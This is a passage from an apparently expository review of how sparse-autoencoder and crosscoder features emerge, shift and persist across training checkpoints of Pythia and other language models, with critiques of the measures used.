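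Some changes don't fit neatly into one pattern. At step 0, latent 20242 fired on "firm" in both senses, as in "hold firm" and "design firm". By the end it fired only on the company sense. The network may have stopped grouping the two senses, or another latent may have taken over the "hold firm" sense. The history of latent 20242 alone can't show which happened, because tracking latents by number gives each one exactly one successor.

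### Measuring how a feature forms

Xu and colleagues also wanted to know whether features form suddenly or gradually, and built a progress measure to find out. They take the 25 tokens, each in its context, that most strongly activate latent $i$ in the final dictionary. They run the same contexts through the network at an earlier step $t$ and collect the activation vectors $A_i^t$. The measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors, minus the average for randomly chosen tokens:

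$$M_i(t)=\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\left(A_i^t\right)-\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}\left(A_{\text{random}}\right)$$

If the 25 vectors have an average similarity of 0.3 early in training and those of random tokens have 0.2, the measure is 0.1. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.3 at the end of training, it is 0.5. A second version of the measure compares the sparse codes that the dictionary at step $t$ gives these tokens, instead of their activation vectors.

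For token-level features the measure was high from the start. For concept-level features it usually started lower and rose smoothly, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that most features form gradually. Features that cover variants of one word, such as "utilize" and "utilizing", fell in between. Repeated tokens explain part of this pattern. Suppose a latent's 25 examples consist of 10 tokens of "-ing" and 15 of "-ed". Of the 300 possible pairs, 150 compare two copies of the same token, so half of the pairs score high before the network has learned that the suffixes are related. Xu and colleagues note this inflation.

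The measure fails when activations collapse, meaning that they all look alike. Early in the training of one GPT-2 small model, the similarity between random tokens rose almost to 1. Since no similarity can exceed 1, a random average of 0.98 caps the measure at 0.02 however well a feature has formed. SAE-Track became unstable at the same point, and Xu and colleagues recommend following features only after the collapse. The collapse was severe in only one of the models they tested. Otherwise, the results for Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B, GPT-2 medium and four deeper layers of Pythia-410M were much like those for layer 4.

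### Directions that keep moving

A warm-started series also gives each latent a path, the sequence of its decoder directions over training. Xu and colleagues computed the cosine between each latent's direction at every checkpoint and its final direction. For typical latents the cosine stayed roughly level at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase, and then levelled off near 1. It must equal 1 at the last checkpoint, where they compare the final direction with itself, so the timing of the rise is the informative part.

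They then marked the point at which each latent acquired the meaning it kept until the end, and found that directions kept moving after that point. "Information" can thus have its own latent from step 0 to step 143,000 while the direction of that latent changes a great deal. Stecher and colleagues found that firing patterns settle before decoder directions in separately trained dictionaries, so the warm start is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is less clear how much of the movement comes from the network. Every new checkpoint gives the dictionary another 15 million tokens of training, and its directions might move somewhat even if the network did not change. Training the dictionary for several more rounds on one unchanged checkpoint would measure that movement.

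### A changed feature or a reused number?

Latent 40671 went from "ignorance" to "Function". Either a feature of the network changed its meaning, or the dictionary stopped using that latent for "ignorance" and further training reused it for something else. Reuse is likely because the dictionary has a fixed size. At step 0 it has only tokens and noise to describe, but by the end it must also cover thousands of concepts, so many latents have to represent something new.

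For shifts from one token to another, reuse seems to me a much better explanation. An untrained network already gives similar vectors to repeated occurrences of both "Function" and "ignorance", so the "Function" feature did not begin when latent 40671 started representing it. The finished network presumably still distinguishes "ignorance" from other words. Both features probably existed throughout, and the latent switched from representing "ignorance" to representing "Function".

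Shifts to a concept are harder to judge. Latent 30867 passed from "Catal" words through "Catalan" to Spanish names, and the network may have broadened a spelling pattern into something about Spain. But "Louisianans" and "Louis" also appeared along the way, so the latent may just as well have moved from one spelling to another before it reached the names. Grouping makes it hard to date when a feature formed. If a latent was noise until step 5,000 and then fired on "compelling", the network may have formed that feature earlier, before the dictionary had a latent free for it.

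Researchers can check for reuse by searching the rest of the dictionary. If latent 40671 stops firing on "ignorance" and another latent starts, the feature has moved to a new number. The 2026 paper *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* discusses a comparison suited to this search.

 

That paper describes a table in which each entry records how much of one latent's activity passes to a latent in the other dictionary. If a latent had been reused, most of its old activity would pass to a latent with a different number. Matching latents by firing patterns would also work, but it would introduce the errors that SAE-Track avoids by following numbers.

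### What the two checks establish

In one of two comparisons to test the method, Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary dictionary on the final checkpoint and compared it with the last dictionary in the warm-started series. Loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and L0 were similar, and the warm-started dictionary reached those scores much faster. So the short training periods are long enough to fit each checkpoint. The comparison doesn't test reuse, because all four measures are averages over the whole dictionary and would stay the same if the latents were renumbered. Paulo and Belrose also found that two ordinary dictionaries for one network can reach similar scores with largely different latents.

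In the other comparison, Xu and colleagues run the series backwards, starting from the final dictionary and updating it on earlier and earlier checkpoints. They worried that token-level features, which come first in the forward series, might use up the latents and leave too few for concepts, so that the features seem to converge only because of the order in which the dictionaries are trained. The backward series gave similar progress curves and decoder cosines, and they conclude that the convergence is a property of the network.

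The progress curves are weak support for that, because neither version of them can detect reuse. The version based on activations uses only the network and, to choose the 25 tokens, the final dictionary. If both series share a final dictionary, the curve must therefore be the same in either direction. The version based on sparse codes does use the intermediate dictionaries, but renumbering all the latents in a dictionary doesn't change the similarity between two codes.

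The decoder cosines depend on the numbering, so they are the better evidence. Even so, directions that wandered at random would also grow more similar to the final ones as the checkpoints approached the end, in both series. But random wandering would not produce a sharp rise at the same stage of training in both, and the similar curves suggest that the network changes most during that stage. They don't show that a given number corresponds to the same feature in both series.

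A stricter test would use Xu and colleagues' existing dictionaries to compare the texts that activate each latent at step 5,000 in the forward and backward series. Latent 40671 is a good candidate. It begins at "ignorance" and ends at "Function" in the forward series. In the backward series it begins at "Function" and could well stay there all the way to step 0, since the untrained network already groups occurrences of that token. The latent would then count as shifting in one direction and maintaining in the other. The share of latents whose two histories agree would be a reasonable estimate of how far the numbers can be trusted.

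Xu and colleagues list reasons why strict tracking from the first checkpoint is impractical, including sparse checkpoints, merging activations and the shifting pattern, and they call SAE-Track "a study tool rather than an engineering evaluation framework". That seems right for averages, such as the three phases, which hold up even when many latents are reused. The history of a single latent needs support from a second measure besides the shared number, such as overlap between the texts that activate the latent at neighbouring checkpoints.

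## How does one dictionary shared by all checkpoints follow a feature?

A crosscoder fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. Each token gets one sparse code, and each checkpoint has its own decoder that reconstructs its activations from that code. A latent therefore has one firing pattern for the whole of training, apart from a threshold effect explained below, whereas a warm-started latent can keep its number while the tokens that activate it change. The crosscoder latent has a separate decoder vector at each checkpoint, and its history consists of the changes in that vector's length and direction.

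### From layers to checkpoints

The crosscoder comes from a preliminary research note by the AI company Anthropic, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to compare the layers of one network and also different networks. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and found that a typical latent was strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, while its direction drifted. They count a feature as the same if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues used one set of directions for all layers, so it treated a feature as the same only while its direction stayed the same.

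Their second experiment is closer to a study of training. They fitted a crosscoder with 1 million latents to two versions of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one before and one after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The latents fell into three clear groups by decoder norm. Most had similar norms in both versions, and each version had between four and five thousand latents with almost no norm in the other. Most of these exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, later found that such latents tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things.

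If the two models are checkpoints of one training run, a latent exclusive to the later one is a feature that formed in between. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this to compare checkpoints in pairs and triplets. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) fits one crosscoder to 32 checkpoints, so each latent can be followed across all of them.

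### One code and many decoders

Let $a^{\theta}(x)$ be the activation vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder sums the scores from all of them:

$$z(x)=\sum_{\theta} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}$$

In the version by Lindsey and colleagues, the code $f(x)$ is $z(x)$ with negative scores set to zero. Each checkpoint's decoder then rebuilds that checkpoint's activations:

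$$\hat a^{\theta}(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}\,f(x)+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty over all checkpoints:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{\theta}\lVert a^{\theta}(x)-\hat a^{\theta}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\theta}\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert$$

Here $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert$ is the decoder norm of latent $i$ at checkpoint $\theta$. Without it in the penalty, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and enlarging the decoders, without making the codes sparser.

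A shared dictionary can follow a feature through the rotation that made direction matching and the warm start fail. Suppose a token's activation is (2, 0) at an early checkpoint and, after a turn of 120 degrees, (−1, 1.73) at a late one. A latent with early encoder row (0.5, 0) and late row (−0.25, 0.43) scores about 1 at each checkpoint, and the scores add up to a code of 2. Multiplying this code by the latent's early and late decoder directions, (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87), rebuilds both activations almost exactly. The same latent therefore represents the feature at both checkpoints, and the change in its decoder direction shows the rotation.

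The penalty adds up a latent's norms over checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues considered taking the square root of the sum of squares instead. Both versions give a weight of 1 to a latent with a norm of 1 at only one checkpoint. If the norm is 1 at all 32 checkpoints, the plain sum gives 32 and the square root only 5.7. The square-root version therefore adds little penalty for extending a latent to checkpoints where it is barely needed, and Lindsey and colleagues recommend it only when finding latents specific to one layer or model is unimportant. The plain sum is better for dating when a feature first appears.

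### Why a near-zero norm counts as absence

Suppose a latent's code is 1 on every token where it fires, and at some checkpoint the activations on those tokens extend a distance $a$ along the latent's direction. A decoder norm $w$ then gives a loss of $(a-w)^2+\lambda w$, which is smallest at $w=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.3$ and strengths of 0, 0.1, 1.5 and 2 at four successive checkpoints, the best norms are 0, 0, 1.35 and 1.85. The norm is zero at the second checkpoint even though the network already represents the feature weakly there. A zero norm can therefore mean either that the feature is absent or that it is too weak for the reduction in error to outweigh the penalty. A researcher who looked only at the norms would conclude that the feature was absent at the first two checkpoints and formed before the third.

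The penalty also lowered the norms at the checkpoints where the feature was strong. Ge and colleagues reduce this effect by replacing the product of code and norm in the penalty with its hyperbolic tangent, which rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. In the example, this raises the norm of 1.35 to about 1.47, while the norm at the second checkpoint stays at zero. They also add a factor that increases the penalty on latents that fire more often. The plain penalty can distort comparisons between models in other ways too, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) replaces it with a top-k rule.

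The overall height of a latent's decoder-norm curve is arbitrary. Multiplying the latent's codes by a constant and dividing all its decoder vectors by the same constant leaves the reconstructions and the penalty unchanged, as He and colleagues point out. The curve's shape over training is informative, but a norm of 0.8 for one latent and 0.4 for another doesn't show that the first feature is stronger. Both teams divide each curve by its maximum before plotting it.

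Ge and colleagues also rescale the activations at every checkpoint to the same average length, so a feature's norm measures its strength relative to everything else in the activations. In a GPT-2 model, the vectors that encode a token's position in the text are very long at the start of training and take up most of the activation's length. Only for this reason do the latents present from the start look weak at first.

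Finally, a latent's activation depends on the final checkpoint as well as the early ones, because the encoder sums contributions from all of them. A latent can therefore fire on French legal text because the final network represents that category, even if the step-1,000 network represents only that the text is French. The early activations on those tokens will still share a direction, so the latent may have a moderate decoder norm at step 1,000. That norm shows that the early activations vary with the latent's firing, but it doesn't show that the early network distinguished French legal text from other French text.

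*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, warns of the opposite error, in which decoder norms can make a latent look too specific because training may suppress a shared direction in one condition or divide one mechanism among several latents. For each latent that looks specific, it tests whether the latent's direction explains anything in the other conditions, including in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. The same test would suit a latent that seems to be missing at a checkpoint.

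A latent whose norm stays high over many checkpoints may also not be in use for that whole time. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that in crosscoders across layers, the latents' norms were spread evenly over the layers, but their function depended on only two layers on average. If the same happens across checkpoints, a latent could look persistent but matter to the network only briefly.

### What the shared code allows and rules out

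A gate that looked only at the code would make a latent active for a token at every checkpoint or at none. Ge and colleagues therefore include the decoder norm in the gate. At checkpoint $\theta$, latent $i$ is active on token $x$ only if

$$z_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\theta}\rVert>t_i$$

where $t_i$ is a threshold that the crosscoder learns. If it is active, its code is $z_i(x)$. Otherwise its code is zero.

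Suppose the threshold is 1 and a latent scores 1.5, 3 and 12 on three tokens. At a checkpoint where its norm is 1, it fires on all three. Where its norm is 0.5, the products of score and norm are 0.75, 1.5 and 6, so it fires on two. Where its norm is 0.1, it fires only on the last. If the norm falls during training, the latent drops its lowest-scoring tokens first, and if the norm rises again, it regains them in reverse order. It therefore can't fire on fewer tokens as its norm grows, or exchange one group of tokens for another.

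This makes unlikely the kind of reuse seen in SAE-Track, where latent 40671 went from "ignorance" to "Function". A crosscoder latent that fired on both words would do so at every checkpoint. Its early decoder would wrongly add the "ignorance" direction to every occurrence of "Function", and its late decoder would add the "Function" direction to every occurrence of "ignorance". Ge and colleagues use this argument to explain why unrelated features should rarely share a latent.

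The same rigidity means that one latent can't represent a feature that narrows. Suppose the early network represents "firm" with strength 1 in both its senses, as in "design firm" and "hold firm", and the late network represents only the company sense. A single latent with a code of 1 on every "firm" has to use the same late decoder vector for both. If the senses are equally common, the best norm, ignoring the penalty, is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on every token. Two latents can describe the change without error, and they can do it in two ways:

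| Description | Latent | Fires on | Early norm | Late norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | P | both senses | 1 | 0 |
| Handover | Q | company sense | 0 | 1 |
| Two features from the start | R | company sense | 1 | 1 |
| Two features from the start | S | "hold firm" sense | 1 | 0 |

Lindsey and colleagues' penalty is the same for both descriptions. In the first, a broad feature disappears and a narrower one appears. In the second, one of two narrow features disappears and no new one appears. Neither description shows that a single feature narrowed. Ge and colleagues add a penalty on latents that fire often, which favors the second description because P fires twice as often as R or S.

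The second description needs many latents when the narrowing is gradual. If a feature stops responding to twenty kinds of context one after another, describing it this way takes about twenty latents, one for each kind. A dictionary with too few latents to spare will approximate the change with one latent that fades while a similar but narrower one rises.

### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, layer 6 of the 160-million-parameter model and layer 16 of the 6.9-billion-parameter one. They chose 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, taking all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 more spread over the remaining 133,000 steps. The dictionaries for the small model have between 6,144 and 98,304 latents, and the one for the large model has 32,768.

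A shared dictionary is still large because each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder. With 98,304 latents, 32 checkpoints and 768 dimensions, these matrices hold about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the language model they describe. Training the dictionary used 800 million tokens, and each token passed through all 32 versions of the model. Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which Ge and colleagues list as a limit on how closely they can space the checkpoints.

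To find out how much accuracy is lost by sharing one code, they also trained a separate sparse autoencoder on every checkpoint with the same settings. The crosscoder reached similar explained variance with a similar number of active latents at each checkpoint, and its trade-off between the two was slightly better at the final one. This is a good result for the crosscoder, since each autoencoder could use all its latents for a single checkpoint. If features changed their firing patterns quickly throughout training, the crosscoder would need many latents for each feature and should do worse than the autoencoders.

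They tested the interpretation of decoder norms separately, with a 6,144-latent crosscoder on Pythia-160M. For each latent and each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the checkpoint's activations whether the latent fires on a token. If the interpretation is right, the probe's error should be small where the norm is high and large where it is near zero. The correlation across checkpoints between a latent's norm and the probe's error averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

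The probe check supports the norm as a measure of how clearly a checkpoint's activations separate the tokens on which a latent fires. But the crosscoder supplies those labels, so the check can't reveal an earlier version of the feature with a different firing pattern. For example, if an early network treats both senses of "firm" alike, a probe for the company sense will do poorly without showing why.

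### Two kinds of history, and a turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues plotted the norms of 50 randomly chosen latents from each model and found two main patterns. Initialization features are present in the untrained network, and their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decay slowly. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at many different times after that, some abruptly and others over a long period. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most latents are initialization features. This fits the usual finding that early layers mostly represent single tokens, and it agrees with Xu and colleagues, who found token-level features at step 0.

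The directions of the emergent latents also change most around step 1,000. A typical decoder vector from before that step is nearly perpendicular to the same latent's vector afterwards. The directions then turn more slowly, and at the end of training they still have a notable cosine similarity with those just after the turn. Emergent latents have small norms before step 1,000, so their early vectors contribute little to the reconstruction and the data barely constrain their directions. Some of the apparent turn may therefore be a change from an arbitrary direction to the feature's real one. Initialization features would give a cleaner measurement, since they have large norms both before and after step 1,000.

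Other evidence still points to a real reorganisation at this stage. Such a reorganisation fits the late-settling directions that Stecher et al. saw in separate dictionaries. He et al. also found the change in word categories without using a dictionary. They trained classifiers to recognise 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix. Median accuracy rose from 0.499, which is chance, at the start to 0.874 at the end, and all 35 categories had become recognisable by step 1,000.

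The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few new features are forming, so the network must be learning something else. To test whether it was learning simple token statistics, Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens, estimated from 10 million tokens. The gap closed quickly for both, and the training loss came close to the lowest value that a model using only those frequencies could reach. They propose that training has a statistical phase, in which the model fits these frequencies, followed by a phase in which it builds sparse features.

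They looked for the same transition in the geometry of the dictionary. For each latent at each checkpoint, they estimate how much of a dimension it has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j\left(\hat d_i\cdot d_j\right)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector at that checkpoint and $\hat d_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. For three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, the denominator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so each vector has two-thirds of a dimension and the total is 2, the dimension of the plane. If all three pointed the same way, each would have a third, and the total would be 1.

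In both Pythia models the total fell and then rose around the turning point. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialization features start out loosely arranged and are then squeezed together to make room for the emergent ones. In the 98,304-latent dictionary for Pythia-160M, the total ended at about 70 per cent of the available dimensions. It reached a smaller share in the larger model, whose dictionary has fewer latents, so the final level depends partly on dictionary size.

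### Do complex features come later?

Ge and colleagues gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the ten texts that most activated each of 100 randomly chosen emergent latents. They asked it to rate each latent's complexity from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings correlated with when a latent's norm peaked ($r=0.309$, $p=0.002$).

A correlation of that size accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. With 100 latents, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.48. Complex features seem to peak later on average, but with many exceptions. The measure also records when a feature peaks, not when it forms, so a feature that forms at step 2,000 and strengthens until step 100,000 counts as late.

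A clearer order appears among features that simple rules can identify. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Ge and colleagues searched for three types:

| Type | What the latent responds to | When it mostly forms |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | which token came immediately before | steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | a token that has occurred earlier in the text, where the next token can be copied from its earlier neighbour | mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
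| Context-sensitive | most of the tokens in certain specific passages | mostly steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

The first two types appear in the order expected from how transformers copy text. Olsson and colleagues had found that the attention heads responsible for induction depend on other heads that pass along information about the previous token. The rules for finding the latents are quite strict. For example, a latent counts as a previous-token latent only if the preceding token is the same word in at least roughly four-fifths of its 20 strongest examples, while the tokens it fires on vary. These rules give a reliable sample of each type, but they miss many latents that behave similarly, and most latents fit none of them.

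Ge and colleagues found the same broad pattern when they changed the set-up. Emergent features also rose around step 1,000 in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds and in a GPT-2 model. The curves were nearly the same when they trained the dictionary on educational web pages, and when they left out every second checkpoint. These comparisons cover only the overall pattern. They don't show whether a particular feature would get the same dates in each run, which matters to a researcher who wants to know when one concept formed.

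### How long does a feature last?

Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. They find that most emergent features last for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints, and conclude that language models retain what they have learned.

To interpret this percentage one has to know how the checkpoints are spaced. He and colleagues list a grid with the same spacing, in which twelve of the 32 checkpoints come at or before step 1,000 and only twelve come after step 9,000. On this grid, different periods of training get very different scores:

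| Period in which the latent is present | Checkpoints | Lifetime | Share of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 to 1,000 | 12 | 37.5% | 0.7% |
| Step 1,000 to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| Step 5,000 to the end | 17 | 53% | 97% |
| Step 14,000 to the end | 12 | 37.5% | 90% |
| Step 47,000 to the end | 8 | 25% | 67% |

A latent that vanishes after step 1,000 has the same measured lifetime as one that forms at step 14,000 and lasts for the remaining nine-tenths of training. This measure should therefore not be used to compare early features with late ones.

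The figure implies that most emergent features appear early and then last almost without a break. A latent that first appears at step 1,000 can score at most 66 per cent. To exceed 60 per cent it needs at least 20 checkpoints, so it can miss only one of the 21 from step 1,000 onwards. A feature that forms at step 3,000 and never disappears scores 59 per cent, just below the threshold, although it is present for 98 per cent of training.

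The fixed threshold of 0.3 causes a different problem, because the height of a norm curve is arbitrary. Suppose a latent has norms of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 at four checkpoints, which gives it a lifetime of two. Doubling the norms and halving the codes changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss, but it raises the lifetime to three. The training procedure probably keeps most latents on roughly similar scales. Even so, setting the threshold at 30 per cent of each latent's maximum norm would remove the dependence on scale, though it would also give a weak latent's small fluctuations as much weight as a strong one's.

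A feature's measured lifetime can also be too short because its history is split among several latents. In the 98,304-latent dictionary, Ge and colleagues found three latents (66688, 53542 and 42307) that all fire on long passages of repeated text. Each appears abruptly, lasts for one continuous period and disappears abruptly, and the periods don't overlap. They would count as three short-lived features, but they look like a single ability to detect repetition that persisted while its firing pattern changed slightly, with the shared code forcing each change into a new latent.

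To see whether the dictionary's size was responsible, they searched dictionaries of several sizes for latents whose direction at any checkpoint had a cosine above 0.7 with this one. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such latent was active at each checkpoint, whatever the size, but the number of different latents that replaced one another grew with the dictionary. A researcher with a small dictionary would therefore report fewer births and deaths for the same feature in the same network. Ge and colleagues found such replacement rarely, and mainly in latents that fire often, so it may not affect the lifetimes of most features. But it does affect the repeated-text latents, which contribute to the model's ability to copy earlier text, and features of this kind are the most likely to interest someone studying a capability.

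### A shared dictionary for the output matrix

A crosscoder can take several versions of any list of vectors as input, not just activations. He et al. fitted one to the output matrix of Pythia models and of OLMo-2-7B. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a token as the next word by taking the dot product of its row and the last layer's activations. The crosscoder's input is a row at 32 checkpoints instead of a token's activations at those checkpoints. Each latent then represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction, and its decoder norm measures how far it moves their scores up or down together.

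This design doesn't require choosing a text sample, because the dictionary covers the whole vocabulary and needs only the saved weights. But it follows only one component of the network, which can lag behind the layers below it.

He and colleagues could compare the shared dictionary with 32 separate autoencoders directly on Pythia-160M. All had 8,192 latents and the same penalty weight:

| | One shared dictionary | 32 separate autoencoders |
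|---|---|---|
| Weights in total | 403 million | 403 million (12.6 million each) |
| Explained variance | 0.776 | 0.729 to 0.824 |
| Active latents per row | 204 | 925 to 1,150 |

The separate autoencoders used about five times as many latents per row as the shared dictionary, but they trained for 100 passes over the vocabulary and the shared dictionary for 300. Part of the gap may also come from the two methods striking different balances between accuracy and sparsity. Ge and colleagues found that both methods used similar numbers of latents on activations, so the shared dictionary's advantage may be specific to the output matrix.

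He and colleagues also tested eight checkpoints left out of the fit, interpolating between the encoders and decoders of the neighboring fitted checkpoints. With the 8,192-latent dictionary, the explained variance was within 0.011 of its level for fitted checkpoints, which suggests that the latents change smoothly between checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint tested was step 10,000, so the test doesn't cover the period around step 1,000, where interpolation is probably hardest.

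An experiment by He and colleagues gives better evidence that the norm curves reflect changes in the network. They trained models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. The median step at which decoder norms peaked was 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, 64 at the normal rate and 32 at four times the normal rate. The same shift appeared in all three dictionaries they fitted to each model. The models' final losses were within 0.06 of each other, so the dictionaries showed a change in timing that the losses would not have revealed. Each model was trained only once.

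The histories of particular latents depend a good deal on which checkpoints the dictionary is fitted to. He and colleagues sort latents by the shape of their norm curves into early-decaying, persistent, late-emerging and two rarer groups. In their main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24.1 per cent were early-decaying. When they fitted a new dictionary to 32 checkpoints of the same model, starting at step 256, the share fell to 0.02 per cent. Losing the early part of each curve doesn't explain the drop, because 25.4 per cent still counted as early-decaying when they cut the main dictionary's own curves at step 256. The group exists because the main dictionary has to describe the nearly untrained network as well as the later ones.

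The penalty weight mattered as much. For Pythia-160M with 8,192 latents, a sweep gave these shares:

| Penalty weight | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 1% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The features of the output matrix appear to come and go in the first row but look nearly permanent in the last. The stronger penalty also lowers explained variance from 0.75 to 0.53, which is some reason to trust the first row more, though no level of sparsity is the correct one. Repeating a fit with another random seed moved the shares by only about one percentage point, so comparing seeds would not have revealed this dependence on the penalty.

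The date of the reorganisation was much less sensitive. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia models, with different widths, penalties and seeds. In 20 of them, the reorganisation fell between steps 512 and 1,600, and in the other it fell in the next window, between steps 1,000 and 3,200. He and colleagues treat the shares of the different histories as qualitative, and compare the small models' dictionaries only at the same width and penalty weight.

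## When does a tracked feature start to matter for a task?

A high decoder norm at a checkpoint shows that the network represents the feature there, but not that its answers depend on the feature. A network might encode that the subject of a sentence is plural and still choose between "is" and "are" based on the nearest noun. To find out when the feature began to matter for choosing the verb, a researcher has to remove it at each checkpoint and check whether the answers get worse.

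### Features that are present but unused

A network can contain information long before its output reflects it. He et al. call information "available" once a linear probe can read it from the network's last activation vector, and "natively expressed" once the network's own output matrix ranks the right answer above the wrong one. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, subject number was available before it was natively expressed, and at that stage no output matrix from an intermediate checkpoint could express it either.

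Xun (2026, *Lagged Coupling*) found a similar lag in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun measured AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for a variable that should determine the answer had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint tested. The AUROC of the 12-billion-parameter model's own output scores started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint.

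Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the change in the answer with the change from equally long pushes in random directions. The two were indistinguishable in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and about two of the five exceptions would be expected by chance. The push had a length of 1 at every checkpoint, while the activations' natural spread along the direction grew up to 57-fold with training and model size, so the null results late in training partly reflect a relatively weak push. Xun reports that stronger pushes did no better, but the study is a single-author preprint, and the tests of its two preregistered hypotheses about timing were inconclusive.

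Changing a model's behaviour by steering a feature also doesn't settle whether the feature matters for the task. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines published latents that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. Steering with these latents strongly changed the model's behaviour, but swapping the natural values of single latents between matched prompts accounted for only a small part of the difference in how often the model declined to answer. Steering shows what the network does when a latent takes a value the researcher chose, which may lie far outside its usual range.

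Removing a feature is the more direct test of whether it matters for a task. In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) found three to five latents, out of several hundred, that closely tracked quantities relevant to the task. Setting them to zero barely lowered accuracy at any stage of training.

It is therefore risky to date knowledge by when latents become active, as Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) do in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They trained a 512-latent dictionary on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints, using activations from 26,074 exam questions. Fewer than 3 per cent of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99 per cent were active at the end. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by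 55.9 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000.

The experiment doesn't score the model's answers, so it can't show whether the model lost any knowledge at step 30,000. The dictionary also contains only the final network's directions. Feature directions turned around step 1,000, so the early network may have separated physics from law along directions that the dictionary lacks. A dip at a single checkpoint could also come from a faulty file. Xun found a corrupted set of public checkpoints for Pythia-2.8B by comparing file hashes, and the same check would be easy here.

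### The indirect effect

*Crosscoding Through Time*, which Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut published at the ACL conference in July 2026, measures removal for every latent of a crosscoder. Take a prompt $x$ such as "The keys to the cabinet", with a correct next token ("are") and a wrong one ("is"). The network's preference for the wrong answer is

$$m(x)=\log\frac{P(\text{wrong token after }x)}{P(\text{correct token after }x)}$$

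The indirect effect of latent $i$ is the change in this preference when the researcher sets the latent's activation $f_i$ to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i(x)=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x)$$

Suppose the network gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, so $m$ is −1.10. Without a latent for plural nouns, those probabilities become 0.3 and 0.4, and $m$ is 0.29. The indirect effect is the difference, 1.39. A positive value means the latent was helping, and a negative one means the network does better without it.

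Removing 16,384 latents one at a time would take 16,384 runs of the network per prompt. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut therefore estimate the effects with integrated gradients. They scale all the latents down together to 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of their values. At each of these ten levels they compute the gradient of $m$, which gives the rate at which $m$ changes with each latent. The estimate is the average gradient times the change in the latent, from $f_i$ to zero:

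$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i=-f_i\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\alpha f},\qquad \alpha\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.9\}$$

The same ten gradient computations cover every latent. Averaging the gradients matters because a latent's influence often levels off. Suppose $m$ falls by 2 as a latent's activation rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the latent's activation is 4. Removing the latent raises $m$ by 2, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so using that gradient alone would give an estimated effect of zero. Three of the ten levels (0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6) lie on the slope, where the gradient is −2. The average gradient is therefore −0.6, and multiplying its size by the activation of 4 gives an estimated increase of 2.4, close to the true value of 2.

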